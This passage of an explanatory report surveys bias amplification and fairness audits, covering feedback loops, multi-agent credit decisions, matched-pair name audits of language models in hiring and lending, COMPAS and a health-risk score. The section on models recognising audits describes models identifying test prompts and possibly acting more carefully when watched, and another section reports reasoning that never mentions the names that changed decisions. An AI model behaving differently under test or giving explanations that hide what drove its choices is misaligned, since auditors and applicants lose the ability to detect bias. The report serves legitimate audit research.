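The relative difficulty of recognizing the class and the group seems to explain much of this. When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the models predicted whether an image was inverted and its content defined the group, the models dampened the bias early in training. They also blended two pictures, one showing the class and the other the group. The models dampened the bias when the group picture was faint and amplified it when the group picture dominated.

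For a lender, this suggests that amplification is more likely if an application reveals the applicant's group more clearly than their chance of repaying. The experiments cannot confirm this, because they covered only images with two classes and two groups. A bank may also be unable to check how easily its model could detect the group, because the check would require building a model to predict a protected trait.

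Hall and colleagues also compared bias amplification with overconfidence, a model's tendency to be right less often than its confidence implies. The two rose together in large models, but in small models amplification fell as overconfidence rose. An auditor therefore can't infer either problem from the other, and has to test calibration separately before relying on an action threshold.

### Mismatched comparisons

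The gap between data and predictions is meaningful only if the two describe similar cases. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) tested this in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* with Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from written prompts. They generated pictures of people in 62 occupations and compared the share of women in them with the share in training images whose captions named the same occupation. Women appeared in 25% of the training images of engineers but 10% of the generated ones.

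However, captions often mention gender when it is unexpected. Among training images of mechanics, 68% of those showing women had a caption that specified the gender, compared with 30% of those showing men. The prompts never mentioned gender. Among engineer images with equally neutral captions, 10% showed women, just as in the generated pictures. The average amplification shrank as the researchers made the comparison fairer:

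| Training captions used for the comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Any that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Those without gender words | 8.66 |
| Those most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Those that meet both conditions | 4.35 |
| Any that name the occupation, reused as the prompts | 0.68 |

With both conditions applied, amplification was still 1.1 points for the prompt "a photo of the face of" a worker and 8.7 points for "a portrait photo of" one.

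This objection applies less to studies such as Hall and colleagues', where the training and test images came from the same source. Even where it applies, someone who types "engineer" still sees few women. It mainly changes the explanation for the imbalance, and perhaps the remedy, because rewriting captions to resemble real prompts may help more than changing the model. A bank has a similar problem if it trains its model on records from branch customers but its new applicants apply online.

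Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, studied OLMo 3, a model whose developer publishes its training data and intermediate versions. They had four successive versions write stories about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't state the worker's gender. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.3 times the first version's after training on example answers and 3.1 times after the final stage.

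The example answers do not seem to account for this. They contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and for most of the 15 occupations they more often described the worker as a man. The first version received a differently worded prompt because it had not yet learned to follow instructions, which may explain some of the initial jump. The later versions all had the same prompt, but the odds still rose from one to the next. Gadhia and colleagues also cite Thaler and colleagues (2026), who found that an earlier OLMo model did amplify links between gender and occupation in its original training text.

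### Feedback loops

All of these experiments use fixed training data, but in practice a system's decisions can determine what data it learns from next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this with an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in area A and black balls for those in area B. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour.

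If both areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, drawing red and finding a crime raises the chance of returning to A from 50% to 67%. A second crime found in A raises it to 75%, and a third to 80%. From this start, the long-run share of patrols sent to A is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The police never learn that the areas have the same crime rate, because they record only the crimes they find on patrol.

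When crime rates differ, the loop shifts patrols toward the area with more crime. The table shows the average result if A's rate is 10%, B's is 11%, and the city divides 1,000 patrols per round between them in proportion to past records.

| Round | Past records, A and B | Patrols, A and B | Crimes found, A and B | B's share of records afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 and 50 | 500 and 500 | 50 and 55 | 51.2% |
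| 2 | 100 and 105 | 488 and 512 | 49 and 56 | 52.0% |
| 3 | 149 and 161 | 480 and 520 | 48 and 57 | 52.6% |
| 4 | 197 and 219 | 474 and 526 | 47 and 58 | 53.1% |

If patrols matched crime rates, B would get 52.4% of them. Its share passes that level in the third round and keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues proved that in the long run B gets every patrol. With rates this close, though, A's records would have to grow by a factor of billions on the average path before B received even 90% of patrols. Larger differences in crime rates speed this up, and a few chance finds can skew a small set of records much sooner.

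Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop because they enter the records wherever the police are. If reports follow the true crime rates and count as much as police discoveries, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B 53.6% of patrols in this example, close to its proper share. With crime rates of 10% and 20%, B would get 73% instead of its proper share of 67%.

The correction is to discard some of the discovered crimes. If 90% of patrols go to area A and the rest to area B, the police drop 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those in B. With 1,000 patrols and a crime rate of 10% in both areas, they would find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B, and keep nine from each. In a simulation based on drug-crime data from Oakland, California, the uncorrected urn model sent almost all patrols to one of two areas, which should have had 56.7% of them. The corrected model settled near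 the right figure. These results come from models and simulations rather than records of police work, and they assume that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go.

Ensign and colleagues point out that lending and hiring systems have the same problem, because they get feedback only on the people they accept. If a lending agent wrongly refuses good applicants from group B, retraining it on the loans it approved may not correct the error.

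Language models can enter a similar loop when they learn from text written by models. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, repeatedly trained a small model on biographies it had written. They then asked it to identify people's professions from real biographies and measured how much its success rate differed between men and women. Their index of this gap was 13.2 after training on human-written text, 15.8 after one round on the model's own text and 20.4 after four. The model's score on a general-knowledge test barely changed in the first round, so a developer who watched only that score would have missed the increase in bias.

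By the fourth round, the model's general-knowledge score had also fallen, from 42% to 34%. The pattern also depended on how the model produced its text. In the runs above, it completed the openings of real biographies. When it instead wrote new biographies from a few examples, the gap rose to 18.8 in the second round and fell to 13.5 by the fifth. By then, the model did no better than guessing on general knowledge, so the gap may have shrunk because the model had become less capable, not fairer. A separate test of gender stereotypes showed no steady rise with either method.

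### Groups of agents

Bias can also change when several agents discuss a decision. Studies of this effect usually compare the group's bias with each agent's own bias rather than with bias in the training data. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) put language models into groups of three and had them predict people's credit risk or income. The agents read each other's answers and reasons for up to five rounds, usually until all three agreed. The table shows the accuracy gap between men and women for three of the groups that predicted income, under two discussion formats.

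| Models in the group | Gap for each model alone (points) | Gap after discussion, by format (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 10.9, 10.8, 11.5 | 13.3, 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 | 9.5, 10.8, 10.9 | 9.2, 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9, 15.8, 8.0 | 8.0, 9.9 |

Across all the groups, discussion usually reduced the accuracy gap slightly. The median change relative to a single member was −3% for income and −8% for credit. But in one comparison in twenty, the gap grew by at least 38% for income or 45% for credit, and on some other measures it grew as much as tenfold. Madigan and colleagues conclude that a bank has to audit the whole group of agents, because audits of its members do not predict the group's result.

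That advice seems sound, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The income test used only 488 people. Even with equal numbers of men and women, the standard error of an accuracy gap would be about 3.6 points, more than the rise in the first row. Every system was tested on the same people, which makes comparisons between systems somewhat more precise. The tests used only 12 groups for income and eight for credit, so the most extreme figures come from very few comparisons. A very large percentage increase can also be small in absolute terms if the original gap was close to zero.

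Other evidence is thin. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) expected disparities to grow as they added steps such as reasoning and debate to an agent's instructions. Their tests, which varied only the names on otherwise identical cases, did not show this. A single model played both sides of the debate, so the result is weak evidence about debate between separate agents. They also found an error in their earlier draft, where the spread across six groups had looked about 2.4 times as large as the noise. They had measured the noise as the difference between two runs, but chance alone makes a spread across six groups about 2.25 times as large as that difference.

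The number of agents may also matter. City St George's, University of London, describes a study in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in which a group's bias changed with its size, so testing a group at one size could miss how biased it is at another. The study used a simple coordination task, not decisions about people. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that researchers still know little about when interaction between agents strengthens or weakens bias.

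### When the training data is secret

Most companies that sell language models do not publish their training data, so an outside auditor cannot measure amplification directly. The auditor can compare a model's outputs with another baseline, but the choice of baseline can determine the result. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model fill in missing pronouns in sentences about occupations, then scored the same outputs against four baselines.

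| Baseline | Influence of occupation on predicted pronoun |
|---|---|
| "He" and "she" equally common | 0.137 |
| "He", "she" and "they" equally common | 0.091 |
| English Wikipedia, part of the model's training data | 0.037 |
| US labour statistics for 2016 | −0.125 |

The model amplified bias relative to Wikipedia and reduced it relative to the labour market. Seshadri and colleagues make a related distinction between comparing a model with its training data, which tests what the model added, and comparing it with real-world statistics, which tests the combined effect of the model and its data. An auditor without the training data can make only the second comparison, and should choose the baseline before seeing the results.

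A bank that adapts a purchased model has more options, because it holds the records it used to adapt the model. It can compare those records with the adapted model's decisions, and run the same applications through the model before and after adapting it, much as Gadhia and colleagues compared successive versions of OLMo 3. If the bank uses several agents, it can compare the group's decisions with each agent's, as Madigan and colleagues did. The bank can run all of these tests without the vendor's data, but it cannot learn from them how much of the purchased model's original bias came from that data.

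## Matched-pair audits of language models and agents

In a matched-pair audit, the auditor submits cases that are identical except for a signal of group membership. For example, an outside auditor can send a lending agent the same application twice, once as Emily Walsh and once as Lakisha Washington, and compare the answers. This doesn't require the agent's training data or the bank's repayment records. If the answers differ by more than they would when the auditor repeats an unchanged application, the name probably affected them.

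In a matched-pair audit, the auditor does not need to know whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Differences in qualifications cannot explain the result, because both applicants in a pair have the same qualifications. But the audit tests only whether the agent responds to the signal that differs between them, such as a name. The lending agent approved 50% of group A and 35% of group B, and it could produce that gap while ignoring names entirely.

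### From employers to models

Economists developed the method to study employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent invented résumés to firms that had advertised jobs in Boston and Chicago. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that résumés with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points on a base of 6.5%. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) puts the gap in that experiment at 2.1 percentage points, while *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* puts it at 1.6 points for comparisons within the same employer and occupation.

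An auditor can send a language model the same application under every name and then repeat the whole test, because the model handles each request separately and does not see the others. An employer would notice a dozen copies of one résumé under different names. Morla and colleagues put the cost of a full run of 1,080 requests to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, at only about $2.20.

### Building the test

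An audit starts with profiles that reveal nothing about the applicant's group. For AgentFairBench, a test that covers hiring, lending and emergency triage, Morla and colleagues wrote 48 profiles of 40 to 75 words. They left out names, pronouns, ages, locations and any employer or school that might signal a group.

They also made some cases clear acceptances, some clear refusals and the largest number borderline, because a small change in a borderline score can change the decision. If a model approves nearly everyone, an applicant's name is unlikely to change the decision. Claude Haiku approved 94% of the borderline loan applications, so finding no bias in its approvals is weak evidence that it is unbiased. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with public weights, also showed no bias but approved only 56% of them, so its result is stronger evidence.

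The auditor then adds names to the profiles. Each AgentFairBench profile appears in six versions, with White, Black and Hispanic names for men and women. Ten volunteers who saw only the names identified the intended race every time.

Each profile also has to appear equally often with each group's names. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) reworded the instructions in one part of their audit, and Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. But their schedule had attached Black names to weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. When they compared the same applications, the effect of the new wording shrank to 0.01 points.

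### Telling bias from noise

Language models often give different answers to the same request. When Morla and colleagues repeated identical requests, Claude Haiku gave the same score only 35% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, with its temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero, did so 97% of the time. Auditors therefore have to measure the noise floor by running each request at least twice.

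It also has to match the statistic that the auditor reports. The first draft of AgentFairBench judged a six-group spread against a two-run difference, which inflated the result about 2.25 times. If k scores vary only by chance, the expected spread between the highest and the lowest is

E[Rₖ] = ∫ [1 − F(x)ᵏ − (1 − F(x))ᵏ] dx

where F(x) is the probability that a score is at most x. The expression in brackets is the probability that x lies between the lowest and highest of the k scores, which rises with k. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points. Two runs then differ by 3.4 points on average, while six scores spread over 7.6 points.

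Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If a model has a 10% chance of approving any request, two answers will differ 18% of the time, but six answers will include at least one disagreement 47% of the time.

The corrected method compares the spread across six groups with the spread expected from six repeated runs. In Morla and colleagues' data, 32 of 40 results exceeded the noise floor under the faulty comparison, and 10 did under the corrected one. Most of those 10 came from settings in which the model barely varied between runs, so the noise floor was close to zero and the ratio of the two spreads meant little.

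This comparison can miss a small advantage that recurs from profile to profile, but a randomisation test can detect it. If names make no difference, each of a profile's six scores could equally have gone with any of the six names. The auditor shuffles the group labels within every profile, recalculates the gap between the highest and lowest group averages, and repeats this 10,000 times. If few of the shuffled gaps are as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

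Auditors also run many tests at once. With 36 tests at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor should expect nearly two false alarms. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84%. Morla and colleagues, like Vohra and Ravikiran, use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant.

An audit that finds no bias is informative only if it could have detected one. Auditors can check this by planting a bias and seeing whether the test detects it. Morla and colleagues subtracted 25 points from the scores for Black women's names in simulated responses, and their test detected the change, but a bias that large is easy to find. Vohra and Ravikiran planted smaller biases in rankings of four applicants, shifting one group by 0.05, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50 places. They recovered estimates of 0.03, 0.08, 0.19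 and 0.48, and only the two largest estimates were statistically distinguishable from zero.

### Newer models and the direction of the gap

Gao and colleagues applied the design to fourteen models and published the results in June 2026. They built four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real job postings, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. Each model acted as a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

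GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 pairs. Only the candidate with the White name got a "yes" in 953 of these, and only the candidate with the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.12% of all pairs, which makes the gap 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. This is similar to the gaps in the field experiments, but the base rates are very different. GPT-3.5-turbo gave a "yes" to 91% of candidates, so it rejected about 8% of those with White names and 10% of those with Black names. Its impact ratio was about 0.98, well above the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule.

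The table shows a selection of the models. Positive numbers favour White or male names, and an asterisk marks a gap that is statistically significant after correction for the number of models.

| Model | Year | White minus Black (points) | Male minus female (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | −0.35 | −5.80* |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | −0.61* | −1.85* |
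| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | −3.01* | −0.84* |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | −0.16 | −0.53* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | −1.04* | −2.12* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | −1.60* | −0.67* |

After correction, seven of the 13 later models favoured Black names, by 0.6 to 3.0 points, and the other six showed no reliable gap.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the later training developers use to make models behave well first pushed them past neutrality and then back towards it. The evidence for that sequence is thin. It includes only one model from 2023, and the two Llama models, released four months apart, differ slightly more than GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini do, so age is clearly not the only factor. A bank that changes its model or accepts a vendor's update would need to repeat the audit.

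AgentFairBench found a difference in the same direction in hiring. Morla and colleagues collected 7,909 decisions from three Claude models and Llama 3.1 8B, and tested 34 combinations of model, domain and instructions. Four combinations showed differences that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. All four were in hiring, and in each, White men's names had the lowest average score. The gap between the highest and lowest groups was 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100, too small to show up in a comparison of spreads. However, the randomisation test does not identify which group is responsible for a difference, and Black men's names scored lowest in one of the two combinations that narrowly missed significance.

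In one of the four combinations, Claude Sonnet selected 50% of candidates with White men's names and 65% of those with Black women's names. The impact ratio of 0.77 fails the four-fifths rule, but it is based on only 24 profiles. No combination in lending or triage survived.

Each condition in AgentFairBench is a single model call with different instructions, and the model executes no actions, so the benchmark does not test agents at work despite its name. In one condition, the model can ask for another piece of information, such as a reference, but it receives nothing and has to decide anyway. Claude Haiku asked in 8% to 17% of hiring cases, depending on the group, and differences of that size could easily be chance. An auditor of a real agent should still measure how often it asks in each group's cases, because an agent that asks for more evidence about one group is in effect deferring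 that group's cases more often.

### Ratings, decisions and rankings

In September 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether question format explains why audits disagree. Martin Lukk had earlier found that models assessing requests for charitable aid favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. To see whether this reversal extends to hiring, lending and triage, Vohra and Ravikiran took 12 AgentFairBench profiles from each domain and gave them 40 different names. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the applications from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applicants at a time. The study used 40,726 requests, including some further checks.

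The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher than White names, about half the advantage Lukk found. The interval for that difference narrowly excluded zero before correction, so a small advantage remains plausible. For yes-or-no hiring decisions, Black names did 0.2 points worse, with a 95% interval from 0.5 points worse to 0.2 points better.

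That interval seems to conflict with the gaps of up to 3 points that Gao and colleagues found, but the two audits used mostly different models. There are also far more chances for a name to change a close decision across thousands of job postings than across 12 profiles, some of which were designed to be clear acceptances or refusals.

Vohra and Ravikiran found that being listed first raised an applicant 0.11 places in the ranking. Measured in standard deviations, this effect was nearly twice the largest demographic effect in the rankings, but the difference could be due to chance.

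*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found a much larger order effect, in the opposite direction, in four other models. Given two résumés, all four models chose the stronger one more often when it came second. For Nemotron-3-Ultra, the difference was 58%. When the stronger résumé came first, Nemotron and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it less than half the time. If an audit always listed White names first, this order effect could look like racial bias. Even if no group suffers, an agent that ranks applicants side by side may be treating some of them arbitrarily.

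The format also affects how much an audit can detect. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from résumés for 14 jobs, Nemotron's average score fell for all 14, but its shortlisting rate fell for only two. If removing three required qualifications rarely changes a yes-or-no answer, changing the applicant's name is unlikely to change it either. An audit that recorded only the final decisions could therefore miss bias in a model's scores.

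The researchers tested whether changing the name on a résumé changed its score. For Indian surnames, they compared names associated with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups with constitutional protection, with other surnames and found no significant difference overall. They also tested 400 first names from five ethnic groups. Three of the four models showed no significant differences, but Nemotron showed 29. For one orthopaedic surgeon's résumé, Nemotron's median score was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. The paper's main text reports little or no bias in any of the models, which is hard to reconcile with Nemotron's results.

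### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises an audit may behave more carefully than it does in ordinary use. An audit is easy to recognise when one request contains four copies of the same application under names associated with different races. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models such requests in a new session and asked what the requests were for. The models described 89% of them as tests of fairness or bias.

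The models also ranked the four applicants equally every time. The applications were identical and the instructions allowed ties, so the equal rankings need not mean that the models were hiding their preferences. The models also ranked the applicants equally when the applications differed only in a detail such as a hobby. This kind of audit therefore can't show whether recognition changed the answers, and it gives no estimate of bias.

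Vohra and Ravikiran disguised the test by mixing applications of different quality in each list. Across all the lists, each race appeared equally often at every level of quality and in every position, so they could still isolate the effect of the name. The models then described only 2% of requests as fairness tests. When a multiple-choice question offered "a test of fairness" as an option, the models chose it for 70% of the disguised lists. But they also chose it for 74% of similar lists with no racial contrast, probably because the question offered it.

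When shown single applications, no model described the request as a fairness test without being asked whether it was one. This gives some reassurance about audits that show one candidate at a time, such as Gao and colleagues', but the evidence is indirect because a model's later description of a request may not reflect what influenced its decision.

### Realistic detail

Many audits use short, artificial prompts, and their results may not hold in a real workplace. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models to screen résumés for technology jobs. The names on the résumés signalled race and sex. Every prompt included an instruction against discrimination, such as a reminder of the law. With simple prompts, the models showed almost no bias.

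They then added details a real employer might include, such as its name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points when the details came from Meta. Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 points to 11. Across all their tests, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

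The effects of other prompt changes were hard to predict. Asking the commercial models to reason before they answered removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity were responsible, but deleting those statements left the gap about the same.

In other experiments, the wording of the job advertisement does seem to matter. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that models with public weights favoured non-White candidates when the advertisement used inclusive language, and penalised them when it used coded language about cultural fit. Those tests stated the candidate's group outright, which may affect the models more strongly than a name does.

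The models' written reasons did not reveal the bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés changed when the name signalled a different race or sex. Karvonen and Marks searched its reasoning in these cases and found no mention of either. A loan officer who reviews an agent's explanations may therefore find nothing wrong with any single decision. The bias appears only when someone submits the same case under another name.

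Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the model's internal activity. They ran the model on synthetic cases and compared its average activity for each pair of groups, such as Black and White applicants. The difference gave them a direction that corresponds to race or sex. During screening, they moved the model's activity along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points in every test and lowered scores on a general-knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a bank that uses a vendor's model over the internet could not apply it.

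### What a name signals

A name conveys more than race and sex. In the AgentFairBench survey of ten volunteers, 56% of the ratings for Black names described the person as being of lower social status, compared with none for White names, and 95% of the ratings for Hispanic names described the person as foreign-born. Morla and colleagues therefore treat any effect as a response to everything a name suggests. If a lending agent marks down an application from Lakisha Washington, a matched-pair audit cannot show whether it reacted to her race or to assumptions about her class. To separate the two effects, an auditor would have to vary race while holding perceived class constant.

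Other parts of an application can carry the same signals as a name. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. With a realistic prompt, models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black Howard University and Morehouse College over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a test of nine models in which ordinary prose in anonymised résumés still revealed the applicant's group. Removing names before an agent reads an application may therefore not remove the bias.

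The choice of cue and question can reverse the result. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini was 1.85 points more likely to offer an interview to a woman than to a man with the same record. Keita and colleagues asked the same model to estimate salaries and found it gave men $899 more on average. They tested five models in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. The men's versions received higher estimates in all ten combinations, by 1% to 2.8%.

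Besides names, their applications differed in titles, pronouns and wording, with words such as "empathetic" in the women's versions and "decisive" in the men's. In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, Keita and colleagues varied the wording and the identity details separately. Masculine wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. The male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four, where they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap. Including differences in wording makes the original result more realistic, because people do describe men and women differently, but it also means that a bank could not attribute the whole gap to the applicant's sex.

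The strongest cue is a direct statement of who someone is. The crowd-audited atlas by Alexander and colleagues used this cue to study how agents act on people's behalf, rather than how they judge applicants. They gave GPT-5.4 a persona of a particular race, gender or political outlook, with 20 personas per group, and had it choose between two everyday actions. Only 25% of the very conservative personas completed the census online, while all personas in the other political groups did. In nearly half of the scenarios, all 20 members of at least one group made the same choice.

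The atlas contains 506 such disparities, but this number does not show how common they are, because Alexander and colleagues were looking for disparities and could rewrite a scenario up to three times if it didn't produce one. They also didn't correct for the number of tests, so some of the 506 may be due to chance. Most are probably real, because when they tested 306 of the scenarios on two other models, the groups' choices followed the same order in more than 90% of them.

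They also asked 500 people which of those 306 disparities most deserved review. People who saw the same pair agreed only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Some accepted a disparity because it matched their stereotypes. A bank that relied on staff or customers to flag an agent's suspicious behaviour might miss bias that those people considered normal.

### What a null result permits

A null result means that any effect is probably smaller than the audit could detect, so its value depends on the audit's size. For yes-or-no decisions, an auditor can estimate the number of pairs needed from the share of pairs that receive different answers, d, and the smallest gap worth finding, g:

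n ≈ 7.84 × d / g²

Suppose a bank's lending agent gives different answers to the two applications in 5% of matched pairs. If the pairs are independent, the bank needs about 3,900 of them for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of one percentage point at the 5% significance level, and about 15,700 to detect a gap of half a point. AgentFairBench has only 24 hiring profiles. With two runs of each, Morla and colleagues estimate a 98% chance of detecting a shift in scores equal to 0.8 standard deviations of the noise, but only a 66% chance for a shift of 0.5.

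An auditor can make a stronger claim by deciding in advance how large an effect would matter and then testing whether the data rule it out. Vohra and Ravikiran used as their threshold the largest penalty that Lukk had found in rankings, 0.067 places. After collecting more hiring data, they ruled out a penalty for Black names of more than 0.052 places. They also found no bias in lending or triage, but the smallest effects they could reliably detect there were 0.13 and 0.23 places respectively, so they could have missed a penalty as large as Lukk's.

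The result also applies only to the conditions the auditor tested. Karvonen and Marks found large gaps in models that had passed simpler tests, so the bank should test the agent with its actual prompt, documents and answer format. If the agent gathers information over several steps, the bank would have to run the whole process under each name, which none of these audits did.

Even if a matched-pair audit finds no difference at all, it leaves one kind of bias untested. Suppose the lending agent gives too much weight to gaps in employment, and such gaps are more common in group B. Both versions of every matched application would contain the same gap and lose the same number of points, so the audit would find no difference. The agent would still refuse group B more loans than the group's repayment record justified. A matched-pair audit also cannot test calibration within groups, because invented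 applicants never repay or default. To test either, the bank needs records of real applicants and what happened to them.

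## Audits that use the records of systems in operation

An auditor with access to operating records can study real people and what later happened to them. The auditor links each person's score, decision and outcome to their group, then compares the groups. For the lending agent, this could show whether applicants from A and B with the same score repaid equally often. Scores, outcomes and group membership are often stored in separate files, so much of the work is joining them.

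### COMPAS

ProPublica's 2016 audit of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, began with a public records request. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, supplied scores for 18,610 people, along with its own classification of their race. The reporters kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases.

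COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and its developer, Northpointe, labelled 1 to 4 as low risk. ProPublica treated a score of 5 or higher as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and it counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend: low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend: higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended: low score | 532 | 461 |
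| Reoffended: higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have a higher score as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe replied that the scores were equally predictive for both groups, and the last row roughly supports that. Both were arithmetically right. ProPublica divided the 805 wrong flags by the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, while Northpointe's standard divides the 1,369 correct flags by all 2,174 flags.

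Chouldechova's identity connects the two results. The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. That ratio is the product of three others: 1.63 for the odds of reoffending, 1.38 for the share of reoffenders flagged, and 0.85 for the number of wrong flags per correct one. The largest ratio is for recorded reoffending, which depends on whom the police arrest as well as on who commits crimes.

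The result also depends on the cut-off. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as a prediction of reoffending, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The gap between the two rates shrank from 21 percentage points to 11, but their ratio rose from about two to about three.

In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found that ProPublica's two-year sample wrongly included people with less than two years of follow-up if they had reoffended, while excluding those who had not. The extra reoffenders raised the recorded reoffending rate from about 36% to 45% and inflated the share of flags that were correct. They had little effect on the false positive rates, which cover only people who did not reoffend, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

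After adjusting for age, sex, prior crimes and later reoffending, ProPublica also found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score. This result is less certain because ProPublica grouped ages into only three bands, although age was the strongest predictor of the score. Age differences within the bands may explain part of the gap.

### A health score and its enrolment threshold

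*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited a commercial score that helps American health systems choose patients for extra care. It used records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The system automatically identified patients for enrolment if their scores were above the 97th percentile. If their scores were between the 55th and 97th percentiles, it prompted their doctors to consider enrolling them. The 97th-percentile cutoff resembles an action threshold, although it is a rank and not a level of confidence.

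The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year, and the hospital used this prediction as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. The algorithm did not use race as an input. Its cost predictions were well calibrated. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Because a count of diagnoses depends partly on how often people see a doctor, Obermeyer and colleagues also checked test results. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes. Differences in spending explained the gap. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, possibly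 because they faced more barriers to care or had less trust in doctors. A model that predicted cost accurately would therefore understate how ill they were.

An audit of selection rates would have wrongly identified white patients as the disadvantaged group. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so they crossed the threshold about 1.6 times as often as white patients. White patients would therefore have had an impact ratio of 0.63, below the 0.8 cutoff of the four-fifths rule.

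Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect of the bias by simulating a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

No real model is likely to match the simulation, which used illnesses that the hospital recorded only after the algorithm had made its prediction. The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data. Among patients above the 97th percentile, 14.1% were Black when the model predicted cost and 26.7% were Black when it predicted active chronic conditions. The patients selected by the chronic-conditions model accounted for 12.1% of total costs, compared with 16.5% for those selected by the cost model, so a hospital that mainly wanted to reduce spending might still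 prefer the cost model.

Doctors did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection from the same score bands would have produced 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have produced 26.9%.

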